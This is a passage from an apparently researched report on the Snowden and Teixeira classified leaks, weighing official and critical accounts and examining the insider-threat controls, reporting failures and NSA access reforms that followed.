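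The two auditors who reviewed analysts' searches were unlikely to catch Snowden. They checked his searches of intercepted communications, but their audits didn't cover presentations, drafts or finished reports.

Snowden tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras a month later. In May 2013 he told his supervisor he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Greenwald published the first story on 5 June, and Snowden named himself as the source four days later. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. He flew to Moscow on 23 June. His supporters say he was trying to reach Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport. Russia granted him asylum that August.

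### How many documents he took

The House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS, a figure its press release acknowledged was an estimate. It is unclear whether the figure counts documents he opened, copied to another place on the network, carried out of the building, or gave to journalists, and each of these numbers may be much smaller than the one before.

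Senior officials have been less definite than the committee about what Snowden took. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received documents from Snowden, quoted two of these officials in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded".

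Snowden calls the figure grossly inflated. He attributes it to a large transfer in 2012 for a programme called HEARTBEAT, which he says two levels of superiors had authorised, according to Courthouse News' *House Report Slams Snowden as Biopic Opens*.

According to a footnote in the committee's review, the count excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army intelligence message system. He would have had no reason to select blank documents to leak, so he must have copied at least some material automatically. This is consistent with the committee's account of indiscriminate copying, but equally consistent with a sanctioned transfer, so it doesn't establish the purpose of the copying.

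By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million documents, or less than a tenth of one percent, so the 1.5 million figure is probably closer to an upper limit on what Snowden took than to a count. The Defense Department still reviewed all 1.5 million for possible damage because it could not safely rule any of them out.

### Whether he used colleagues' credentials

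The committee also found that Snowden asked several co-workers for their security credentials so that he could open information he could not otherwise access. The best public evidence concerns one of them, a civilian employee. In a February 2014 letter to Congress, the NSA said this employee had admitted letting Snowden use his digital certificate to reach classified information. According to the letter, Snowden then captured the man's password without his knowledge. The employee did not know that Snowden meant to disclose anything. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance, and he resigned.

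A November 2013 Reuters report, citing a single unidentified source, gave a much larger number. It said Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their passwords, as ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) recounts. The NSA's letter did not support a number that large. It mentioned two other people who had lost their access, a member of the military and a contractor, but did not say what either had done.

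Snowden answered in January 2014: "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers." The NSA's letter contradicts the first claim but not the second, since it describes the deception of only one colleague. That employee admitted his part and lost his career over it, which makes the NSA's version of the incident more convincing, although no court has tested it.

### The committee's portrait of him

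All 22 members of the committee, from both parties, signed the review. They described Snowden as a disgruntled employee and "a serial exaggerator and fabricator". The committee published its summary in September 2016, one day before the release of a sympathetic film about him, and the full text, with redactions, in December. On the date of the review, members wrote to President Obama urging him not to pardon Snowden, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath*.

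Gellman replied that four of the summary's six examples of lying were "egregiously false". He disclosed his own interest, since he was writing a book about Snowden, but some of his evidence was specific:

- **Army discharge.** The committee wrote that Snowden had shin splints and not the broken legs he claimed. Gellman had seen Army paperwork that gave the diagnosis as stress fractures in both shins. The committee's source was an NSA security official.
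- **High school diploma.** The committee wrote that he never earned an equivalent qualification. Gellman had seen a Maryland state record showing that he passed the test in 2004, with a score of 3550 when he needed 2250.
- **Performance evaluations.** The summary accused him of doctoring them. Gellman wrote that he had changed only how his evaluation appeared on screen, to demonstrate a security flaw with his supervisor's permission.

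The committee's full review weakens all three claims in its summary. In one footnote, the committee concedes that untreated shin splints can turn into stress fractures, and in another it mentions the claim that official records show a diploma. In the main text, it describes the tampering with the evaluation as a change to the font. It still left the summary unchanged. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) noted that the full review contained evidence contrary to the earlier claims.

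The exchange also reflects badly on Snowden in some respects. He wrote online in 2006 that he had no high school diploma, but his 2012 résumé claimed that he had finished at "Maryland High School". Gellman agreed that Snowden had lied about his medical leave. The committee also accused Snowden of finding the answers to an NSA employment test among the files he had copied. It cited a magazine article that quoted the NSA's deputy director. Gellman doubted that such an experienced engineer would have needed the answers.

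These errors weaken the committee's judgment of Snowden's character more than its account of how he copied files. The committee based that account mainly on the NSA's technical records, and Snowden does not deny taking documents.

In discussing Snowden's motive, the committee stressed that the copying began a few weeks after a quarrel at work. In June 2012 he installed a software update that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When a manager sent a sarcastic email about it, Snowden replied to everyone and added a senior executive. A supervisor of his contract rebuked him, and he apologised. The committee contrasted this timing with his later claim that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when Clapper misled Congress about surveillance.

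Snowden insists that he took documents out only after Clapper's testimony, and that the 2012 transfer was authorised work. But he was already asking Greenwald for a secure way to send documents in December 2012, so he had decided to disclose something at least three months before Clapper spoke. This weakens his account of the timing, but it doesn't prove that the quarrel was his reason. According to the committee's interviews, a colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, while a colleague in Hawaii remembered that he saw no violation of Americans' privacy and had no qualms about the NSA's mission. The committee heard both accounts second-hand.

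The committee also stated that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow. It blacked out most of the supporting detail. Its summary cited a Russian parliamentarian for the claim that Snowden had shared intelligence, but Snowden said the parliamentarian was only speculating. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied that a former NSA deputy director involved in the investigation did not believe Snowden had cooperated with Russia or China.

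### Whether he could have complained safely

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this, but it did find that he had visited an NSA compliance office in June 2012, upset at failing a training course on surveillance rules. In April 2013, after he had approached journalists, he also emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. Neither contact amounted to a complaint about a surveillance programme.

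In a reply quoted by International Business Times' *Edward Snowden News*, Snowden pointed to the committee's own record of him taking complaints to his superiors "again and again". Those complaints were about management, training and pay, so they do not support what he told the European Parliament. They do show that a contractor could be rebuked for going over a manager's head. After the quarrel about the software update, an NSA official told Snowden that no contractor should "call out or point fingers at any government manager", whether or not the contractor agreed with the manager.

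The House committee argued that Snowden would have had legal protection. A 1998 intelligence whistleblower law let contractors take certain complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and the House committee says it routinely hears from contractors this way. A Defense Department regulation also required senior officials to prevent adverse action against anyone who reported questionable intelligence activities. An official from the intelligence agencies' inspector general's office told the committee that this regulation covered Snowden.

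Independent assessments were less reassuring. Greenberg (2015), in *Hillary Clinton claims Edward Snowden had whistleblower protections, didn't use them*, noted that the 1998 law covers only an "urgent concern", which excludes disagreements about policy. The NSA could have answered that its programmes were lawful. Thomas Gimble, an acting inspector general, told the House in 2006 that the law's title was "a misnomer" because the law gave no statutory protection from reprisal. The committee itself conceded that the law does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. President Obama issued a directive against retaliation in 2012, but according to the National Whistleblower Center, it originally left out contractors and created no right enforceable in court.

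From 2008, intelligence contractors working for the Defense Department, including at the NSA, could take a retaliation claim to a jury. Defence contractors as a whole filed only 25 cases in about four years, according to *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. Congress then removed the right for intelligence contractors. POGO treats it as gone by the time of Snowden's disclosures, but the committee points out that the exclusion took effect only in July 2013, a month after his first leaks. The date would have made little difference to him because, as the committee reads the earlier law, it mainly protected people who reported violations related to a defence contract, and he objected to surveillance policy and its constitutionality.

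Snowden also had a discouraging example in Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who had taken allegations of improper contracting to an inspector general and both intelligence committees. Drake's supporters say this made him a target. Prosecutors later charged him with several felonies in a separate matter, but their case collapsed.

The NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, said "Snowden could have come to me". In 2016 an outside panel found that Ellard had himself retaliated against a whistleblower. The Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017) reports that the Pentagon later rejected that finding and cleared him.

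The committee is right that Snowden had a lawful channel and did not use it. Its claim that the channel was safe relies largely on a department's internal regulation, and a contractor in 2013 had good reason to doubt that the regulation would protect his job.

### What the courts and Congress did

Greenwald's first story revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, which included details of calls but not their content. The ACLU had long tried to challenge NSA surveillance but could not prove in court that the programme existed until the leak.

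In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised in section 215 of the Patriot Act. The judges wrote that if the government's reading of the section were correct, the government could also collect everyone's financial and medical records in bulk. They did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution.

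In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection of phone records under section 215 on 29 November that year, after a six-month transition. Obama's officials had recommended the change in 2014, after the leak, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Implementation of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015).

A second appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, went further in *United States v. Moalin* (2020), holding that the collection of phone records had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and may have violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But it upheld the four defendants' convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at their trial.

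### The damage that officials assert

Those rulings concerned one programme. The committee argued that the vast majority of the documents Snowden took described military, defence and intelligence work and had nothing to do with privacy. It wrote that the agencies had lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives because of his disclosures, and that repairing the damage would eventually cost billions of dollars. The Defense Department's review identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight of them concerned military capabilities and would put troops at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the documents.

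Outsiders can't check most of this, because the committee's examples of damage are blacked out. The claim about Russia and China is also conditional, since the Defense Department was estimating the worst that could follow from everything Snowden might have taken. The intelligence agencies examined a much smaller set, mainly documents published in the press, and the committee reported massive damage from those as well. In Wizner's view, the committee could not point to "any remotely credible evidence" of harm.

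Gellman believed that the disclosures had done much more good than harm, but he did not claim that they had done no damage, and he questioned what should count as damage. After he and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into the links between technology companies' data centres, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decided to encrypt those links. The NSA probably lost a source of intelligence and had to seek data from the companies through legal process instead. The agency could reasonably count that as damage, but the encryption also protected the companies' customers from a form of surveillance they had not known about.

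## Maintenance staff and unreported warnings: the Teixeira disclosures

Snowden administered servers, and his privileges let him search drives that ordinary users could not open. Jack Teixeira had a lower-level technical job, maintaining classified workstations for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He used one of them to search for secrets unrelated to his work. Of the three leakers' jobs, his was the most like an operations job.

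The main account of how Teixeira's unit dealt with him is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). The Secretary of the Air Force ordered the investigation to find out whether the unit had followed security rules and what its working environment was like. The Justice Department handled the criminal case separately.

### From clearance to arrest

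Teixeira enlisted on 26 September 2019 and served in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a reserve force that the state and the federal government share. Officials cleared him for Top Secret and SCI on 29 June 2021. That October he began the first of two consecutive tours of federal duty at his home base, Otis Air National Guard Base, as a computer specialist in the 102nd Intelligence Support Squadron, part of the 102nd Intelligence Wing.

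The FBI assessed that Teixeira began posting classified information on Discord as early as February 2022, about seven months after he received his security clearance. Prosecutors put the start at around January 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. At first he typed paragraphs of text for an online group that discussed wars and world affairs, and other users passed some of it on.

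Around January 2023, Teixeira began posting photographs of documents. He reportedly feared being caught transcribing them in the secure work centre, so he took documents home and photographed them there. He evidently thought this was safer than typing at his desk, though carrying paper out of a secure building seems more dangerous. By then, colleagues had caught him reading intelligence and taking notes at work, and supervisors had twice told him to stop. The risk of being seen may therefore have led him to change his method rather than give up.

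The photographs also revealed more than the typed text. Nearly all showed standard classification markings, so readers could tell the documents were official. The documents covered the war in Ukraine, including troop locations, and other subjects.

Teixeira disclosed hundreds of documents, far fewer than Manning's 700,000 or more. But many of his were Top Secret and some contained compartmented intelligence, while Manning released nothing marked above Secret. A limit on bulk copying would have done little to stop Teixeira, because he took a few documents at a time for over a year.

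Shortly before his arrest, Teixeira destroyed and disposed of his electronic devices, deleted his online accounts and encouraged his online acquaintances to do the same. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, about fourteen months after the date the FBI gives for the first posts.

### The plea, the sentence and the court-martial

On 4 March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty in federal court to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. These were all the counts he faced, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His plea agreement called for between 11 and nearly 17 years in prison, Richer (2024) reported in *Pentagon leak suspect Jack Teixeira pleads guilty in federal court*.

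The judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years on 12 November 2024, according to DW's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2024). She added three years of supervised release and barred him from contact with foreign agents. She also told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

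The Air Force separately charged Teixeira with one count of disobeying a lawful order and two of obstructing justice, according to Air Force Times' *Discord leaker may face court martial as Air Force levies new charges* (2024). In March 2025, he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice at a court-martial at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts. A military judge gave him a dishonourable discharge and no further time in custody, according to West Hawaii Today's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to military obstruction charges* (2025). The plea agreement dropped the charge of disobeying orders, according to a family spokesperson cited in ABC News' *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. The military court therefore never ruled on his supervisors' orders to stop reading intelligence.

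Attorney General Merrick Garland said Teixeira had shared secrets to impress anonymous friends on the internet. Teixeira described his motive differently at his court-martial, saying that his punishment "was worth it" if he had saved one life in what he called a "money-grabbing war", CBS News reported. Garland's explanation fits his choice of audience better, because he posted to a group of online acquaintances, whereas Manning and Snowden went to people who would publish. If the prosecutors' date for his first posts is right, he also began posting before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in late February 2022.

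The acting US attorney in Massachusetts, Joshua Levy, said the leak had caused "exceptionally grave and long-lasting damage" to national security. He gave no example in the sentencing announcement, and "exceptionally grave" is the wording that defines the Top Secret level.

### A login for repairs that also opened the intelligence

Teixeira had to log in to several classified systems, including JWICS, to maintain his colleagues' workstations. The same access let him read the intelligence sites on JWICS. The Air Force Inspector General found that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence it carries.

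Officials had cleared him so that he could do this work. It makes sense to clear technicians to the level of the machines they repair, because they may see secret material by accident, on a colleague's screen or in a file that won't open. But a clearance granted as a precaution against such accidents gives a technician no reason to go looking for intelligence.

Teixeira made hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his duties. Neither the inspectors nor the prosecutors describe him using a technician's privileges to get past access restrictions. He had a technical post, as Snowden did, but he seems to have relied on open search to read the documents, as Manning did on SIPRNet.

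Further restrictions may have kept him out of some reports on JWICS, and the inspectors' summary does not list the sites he failed to open. He could still read enough to follow the war in Ukraine in detail.

### How staff came to treat access as permission

Inspectors asked members of the wing how they enforced need to know. Some believed that anyone with a Top Secret and SCI clearance and access to classified systems had approval to examine whatever they could find on JWICS. A colleague who believed this would have had no reason to object on seeing a technician read about troop movements.

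The inspectors found that the need-to-know rule applied to technicians as it did to everyone else, but that the wing did not enforce it. They did not find that the Air Force had formally exempted technicians. Teixeira's own supervisors invoked the rule in September 2022 when they ordered him "to cease all research where he did not have a need to know", which would have made no sense if maintenance staff had been free to read what they liked.

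But the written guidance gave the staff reason to be confused. Most of it, like Executive Order 12968, made the person granting access responsible for determining need to know. The inspectors judged that this approach "has become insufficient" now that so much classified information is available digitally. For Top Secret and compartmented material, the principle had expanded to require that readers acquire only information essential to their assigned duties, but only a limited number of security standards included this requirement. An airman who consulted the other standards could reasonably conclude that someone else was responsible for deciding what he could read.

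The squadron ran an effort called "know your why", which encouraged technicians, including Teixeira, to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission and why the classified networks had to keep running. The inspectors called this improper because the briefings contained information classified at a higher level than that purpose required. They also found that the effort made it less clear when to question a person's need to know.

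Each week the squadron invited technicians to hear classified intelligence that they did not need for repairs. This weakened the simple rule that technicians fix the system and leave the intelligence alone. A supervisor who then saw a technician reading more intelligence at a terminal had to explain why the briefing was allowed and the reading was not. The supervisor could answer that someone had selected the briefing material but not what Teixeira read on his own. The squadron could have explained the network's importance in an unclassified talk, or in one at a lower classification level.

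### Four incidents in about six months

Members of the unit noticed Teixeira's interest in intelligence at least four times before his arrest.

In July or August 2022, someone saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret and SCI websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record. By the FBI's dating, he had already been posting classified information for at least five months.

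On 15 September a member of the unit saw Teixeira looking at intelligence products again, this time while writing on a sticky note. Someone confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. His supervisor and another member recorded the event in a memorandum for record, an informal note for the unit's own files. They told him to stop taking notes on classified information and gave him the order about need to know.

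The third incident took place on 25 October at an intelligence briefing that leaders attended. Teixeira asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others, using what seemed to be compartmented information that he had no need to know. When the leaders questioned how highly classified the information was, he replied that it was classified but also available from open sources. The inspectors did not believe this. The unit again ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and wrote a second memorandum.

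On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence again, despite the two orders. This led to another memorandum, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After internal discussion, the squadron told security officials, but it gave them what the inspectors called "a substantially minimized version" of the concerns and did not pass on the memoranda. The security officials took no further action, and Teixeira was not arrested for another ten weeks.

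The incidents became easier to interpret over time. Someone who saw Teixeira reading an intelligence site once might have thought he was curious or testing the connection, but repair work could not explain the sticky note. In October he showed a room of people that he had retained detailed intelligence, and gave an excuse that someone could have checked. By January he was disobeying direct orders. No security official could review the whole sequence, because nobody recorded the first incident and the memoranda about the others stayed within the squadron.

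His supervisors' orders also depended entirely on his cooperation. The inspectors describe no change to his account or his building access after any of the four incidents. After the October order, he could search JWICS as before.

All four discoveries came from people who happened to see or hear something. The inspectors' summary mentions no automated alert about Teixeira's searches, although he made hundreds of them.

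### Why three people did not report him properly

The inspectors concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report specific information about him to security officials and intentionally failed to do so. His supervisors knew he was reading material he shouldn't. But the U.S. Air Force said in its public statement on the report, *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, that the investigation found no evidence that his supervisory chain knew he was disclosing anything, on Discord or elsewhere.

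Those who knew more feared that security officials might "overreact". In 2011, Thomas Ferguson had told senators that supervisors had a similar fear. According to the inspectors, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access to systems and buildings and alerted other authorities if they had learned the full story. That would have been the right response to what he was doing, but it may have looked out of proportion to supervisors who thought he was an overcurious young technician.

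Two features of the military's rules made it easier to keep the matter inside the squadron. The first was the guidance on reporting. The rules clearly required any actual or potential compromise of compartmented information to be reported to the proper security official. For security incidents in general, however, Defense Department and Air Force instructions differed, and some allowed a report to the chain of command. Some members of the wing mistakenly thought that telling a supervisor was enough here too. That may excuse the colleagues who saw Teixeira and told his supervisor, but not the three people who, the inspectors found, knew what they had to do.

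Local commanders could discipline airmen on state duty themselves. Teixeira was on federal duty, so a separate squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland had administrative control over him, and local commanders had to coordinate with it before punishing him. Some witnesses said this took extra time. According to the inspectors, frontline supervisors might avoid the coordination by giving a spoken warning or writing a memorandum for record instead. A number of airmen collected such memoranda without facing the usual series of increasingly severe punishments, which suggests that Teixeira's growing file was a common result of how the unit handled misconduct.

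A full report would also have had to pass through the wing's information protection office and then a liaison at a higher command before reaching the Air Force's Counter-Insider Threat Hub. The hub is a central office that combines warning signs from sources such as computer monitoring, personnel security and law enforcement. This process depended on someone being willing to report a colleague, and in Teixeira's case it never properly started.

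### Night shifts, printers and an unread background check

Teixeira worked on a three-person night crew. When there was no intelligence mission at night, the crew were the only people in the building. It was an open-storage facility, where staff could leave Top Secret and compartmented material out of safes. The crew's main tasks were to keep the heating, ventilation and air conditioning working and to answer the phones. Maintenance inspections sometimes left one of them alone for hours in another part of the facility.

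The unit had no controls on who could print what and no rules for handling printouts. The inspectors concluded that anyone on the night shift could easily have opened JWICS sites and printed large quantities unsupervised and undetected, though the summary does not establish which documents Teixeira printed at night. The night crew's main job was to watch the air conditioning, so they had little reason to print intelligence, and even a simple log of print jobs could have shown that something was wrong.

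The crew's size offered little protection. Three people on a shift can watch one another only if they stay in the same room and consider doing so part of their job. Members of the wing told inspectors that they trusted co-workers without verifying their access or need to know. The wing also did not require a second person's approval to print, which would have been a form of two-person control.

The unit also lacked information that other officials had. Teixeira's clearance investigation had turned up some negative information. The officials who decided his case weighed it against the rest of his record, under what they call the "whole person" concept, and cleared him. They told the wing that he had passed, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does not routinely share details of its background checks with a person's unit.

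The inspectors didn't dispute the decision to clear him. They noted signs that he could have been subject to enhanced monitoring, and thought the unit might have acted more quickly on what it later saw if it had known of the concerns. That is most plausible for the first incident, when the supervisors had the least to go on. They still held back when they knew of four incidents, so it is doubtful that an older and vaguer warning would have changed their minds by then.

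Sharing such details widely also has drawbacks. Applicants may be less frank with investigators if they expect their future supervisors to read the file, and a supervisor may treat a cleared person as a suspect over something officials have already considered. The clearance officials could have avoided much of this by giving Teixeira's supervisors only a recommendation to monitor him.

### The state of the wing, and the punishments

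A separate team from the Air Force Inspection Agency examined security across the wing and found that the programme for protecting classified information had been ineffective, with no meaningful activity before 2023. Leaders had concentrated on immediate needs, such as processing clearances and granting access, and had not given the programme enough support. The wing thus put little effort into checking what people did once they had access. Its own inspection data had shown concerns since 2020, but the programme had not improved enough.

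The team also held group sessions with 199 full-time and part-time members, 80% of whom felt that security training was ineffective. They wanted group discussions instead of training crammed into an annual day with numerous other mandatory subjects. Members described colleagues who left classified terminals unlocked, followed one another through secure doors, and went without badges, which nobody insisted they wear.

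The figure measures opinion, and hindsight may have made people more critical of their training because these sessions took place after the arrest. Better training would not obviously have stopped Teixeira, who had received extensive training and two direct orders. It might have done more for the people around him, some of whom did not know where to report what they saw.

From 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders took disciplinary or other administrative action against 15 people, ranking from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. The penalties ranged from removal from a post to punishment without a court-martial. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command. Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the wing's intelligence group, faced administrative action over the unit's culture and compliance. The Air Force had already suspended the commanders of Teixeira's squadron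 and of the detachment that administered airmen on federal duty, and it then removed both permanently. It had taken the intelligence group off its mission when it discovered that Teixeira was the source of the leak, and had given the work to other organisations.

### One culprit, one unit or the network

The inspectors named Teixeira's deliberate actions as the primary cause and the unit's failures as contributing factors. Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, singled out the intentional failure to report and the unit's poor security culture. In June 2023, General Daniel Hokanson, the chief of the National Guard, had said that investigations so far had shown no systemic problem with who had access to the most sensitive secrets (Shane, 2023, *Intel leaks 'will never happen again,' vows top National Guard officer*).

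There are good reasons for this view. Teixeira chose to leak, and he continued after two orders to stop. JWICS served users across many agencies, so its design alone cannot explain why this leak came from this unit. Most units would presumably call security before a member's fourth incident, and the inspectors estimated that a proper report could have shortened the disclosures by several months.

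Prompt action would have shortened the leak but not prevented it. If the supervisor had reported the first incident in the summer of 2022, and security officials had cut off Teixeira's access the same day, he would already have been posting for about five months, though he probably would not have begun posting photographs. The unit's failures explain much of how long the leak lasted, but they do little to explain why a repair technician could read intelligence about the war in Ukraine.

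Hokanson's remark does not answer that question either, because it was about who had access. Teixeira was entitled to an account because he maintained the system, and the problem was how much that account let him read.

The investigation's terms of reference also favoured an explanation centred on the unit. The Secretary had asked about compliance with policy and the environment at one wing, so the inspectors looked for people who had broken rules, and they found many. They had no comparable instruction to ask whether JWICS should have let a technician search for intelligence at all.

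Even so, much of their evidence concerned arrangements outside the wing. Four of the six indirect factors they listed came from rules or procedures that the wing did not set: inconsistent guidance on reporting, outdated guidance on need to know, the slow process for disciplining airmen on federal duty, and the practice of withholding details of background checks from units. The punishments did not reflect this balance, as all the posts that the Air Force named in its statement belonged to the wing or to the detachment that administered its airmen.

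The strongest evidence that the design was at fault is the inspectors' finding that technicians do not need intelligence content to do their work. If that is right, an account limited to maintenance would have hindered the mission little, and it would have worked even with negligent supervisors. Teixeira could still have picked up papers in an open-storage building at night, read a workstation he was repairing, or listened at the weekly briefings, but he could not have searched for whatever interested him. The Air Force said afterwards that it was improving how it enforced need to know for both electronic and printed information, alongside a wider Defense Department review.

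## What was done to narrow access, and what auditors found

The Air Force's promise to enforce need to know came twelve years into a government-wide effort against insider threats, meaning people with authorised access who might misuse it. President Obama began that effort on 7 October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. According to the White House, the order adopted proposals from a committee that officials had set up after the WikiLeaks disclosures.

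### The 2011 order on insider threats

*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) covers every agency that runs or uses a classified network, along with its contractors. It required each agency to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had a year to write minimum standards for these programmes, and the standards would bind the whole executive branch. The government-wide programme was to include audits and monitoring of what users did on classified networks.

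The order was mainly a plan for catching people who misused their access. It did not mention role-based access, which Senator Collins had recommended seven months earlier, and it opened with the statement that national security requires classified information "to be shared immediately with authorized users around the world". Agencies could still choose to narrow what each person could search.

Agencies also kept much of the responsibility for enforcement, and graded themselves each year. The task force could make independent assessments, but it could not examine an agency's facilities or systems without first consulting the agency's head. Agencies with very sensitive programmes have good reason to want this rule, but it also prevents surprise inspections.

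One clause barred the new programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. It added no protection beyond those laws, so it did not help a contractor in Snowden's position.

Snowden began copying files in bulk nine months after Obama signed the order. He took them from an agency whose director shared responsibility for the technical protection of classified networks. The task force's standards were not due for another three months, but he continued copying until May 2013, well after the deadline had passed.

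### Secure the Net

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, the NSA started a programme called Secure the Net. It grew to 40 measures that tightened controls on computers and data and increased oversight of staff. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general for an audit, which was published as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors picked the seven measures they thought most relevant to the risk from insiders. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its sites in Texas and Utah, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the measures or the sites at random, so their results do not give a failure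 rate for the whole programme.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Administrators with more power than their tasks need | In place |
| Count of system administrators | Privileges that nobody has reviewed | In place |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | One person working on servers alone | Partly in place |
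| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Use of someone else's password | Partly in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Needlessly many people who can reach whole machines | Not effective |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Files leaving on discs and drives | Not effective |
| Monitoring of privileged users | Copying that nobody notices | Not effective |

The new administration model was the closest the NSA came to role-based access for people in Snowden's old job. It sorted administrators into tiers and gave each tier only the privileges its tasks required. The Department of Defense Inspector General confirmed that the model and a supporting policy existed, which is a weaker finding than showing that administrators could no longer search colleagues' drives, as Snowden had done.

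#### Counting the people with special powers

Before the Snowden leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave ODNI a figure taken from a manually kept spreadsheet. The agency no longer had the spreadsheet when auditors asked for it.

The NSA then removed privileges from one group of users and made them explain by email why they should get them back. The agency's deputy chief information officer said it had removed these privileges "arbitrarily". Users reapplied from July to September 2013, but the NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July. It did not make its other privileged users reapply. Once people began to re-enrol, the number of privileged users rose steadily through May 2016, when the auditors' timeline ended.

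The NSA also could not show that it had reduced the number of data transfer agents, the people who may move data on removable media. It had kept a list of them by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak. In January 2014 the agency made all agents reapply. By March it had received fewer requests than the number of agents it estimated it had before, so it declared a reduction, although officials admitted that they could not support the estimate. The number of approved agents rose over the following year.

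The figures are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how large these increases were. The increases also don't prove that the NSA ended up with more privileged users or transfer agents than it had in Snowden's time, because a count that restarts from a low point will rise as people who need access regain it. The auditors objected that the NSA had presented the new count as a cut, when it should have used it as a starting point for cuts.

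The measure was called a reduction in transfer agents, and the NSA had listed it as complete. But the deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had meant to overhaul how it approved the agents and had not designed its actions to reduce their number. This explanation has some merit, because an agency that knows and has vetted each of its transfer agents is safer than one with a corrupted list, even if there are just as many of them.

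#### Locks, passwords and monitoring

The rule for data centres and machine rooms required two authorised people to be present. The auditors found unlocked server racks at all the sites except headquarters, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Locked racks matter because they still protect the servers when one person walks away, and two people who enter a room together may not watch each other for the whole visit, as Teixeira's night crew showed.

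Two-stage authentication makes a captured password less useful by requiring administrators to prove who they are in two separate ways. The NSA had not extended it to all system and network administrators, or even to everyone in the group it considered the highest risk. Officials had followed no formal process when they chose whom to start with. The measure might not have stopped Snowden, though, because a colleague had also lent him a digital certificate, according to the NSA's letter to Congress.

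The most serious gap was in monitoring, because Snowden had copied files for months without setting off an alarm. Three years later, the NSA still lacked technology to monitor everything its privileged users did.

#### The NSA's reply

The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The deputy chief information officer repeatedly told them that the agency had prioritized acting over assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. The NSA finished its risk assessment in April 2016, after it had reported most of the measures complete.

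Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the agency's progress "a good news story" and wrote that no single measure could remove the danger. He said NSA systems had to stay flexible because missions changed daily with world events, and because the move from "need to know" to "need to share" and a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies had changed how the NSA's technology had to work. The NSA carried most of the technical burden of that change.

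His argument could explain why the number of administrators rose, because a larger shared system needs more people to run it, but it doesn't explain unlocked racks or missing records. An accurate list of staff with special privileges matters more if those staff change often.

Smithberger also asked the auditors to describe the agency's approach as urgent and "reactionary", and to drop the remark that it cared more about action than about risks. The auditors agreed that the approach had been reactionary but did not change their text. When the audit became public, the NSA told a trade publication that it had never stopped strengthening its internal controls, according to FCW's *Watchdog*.

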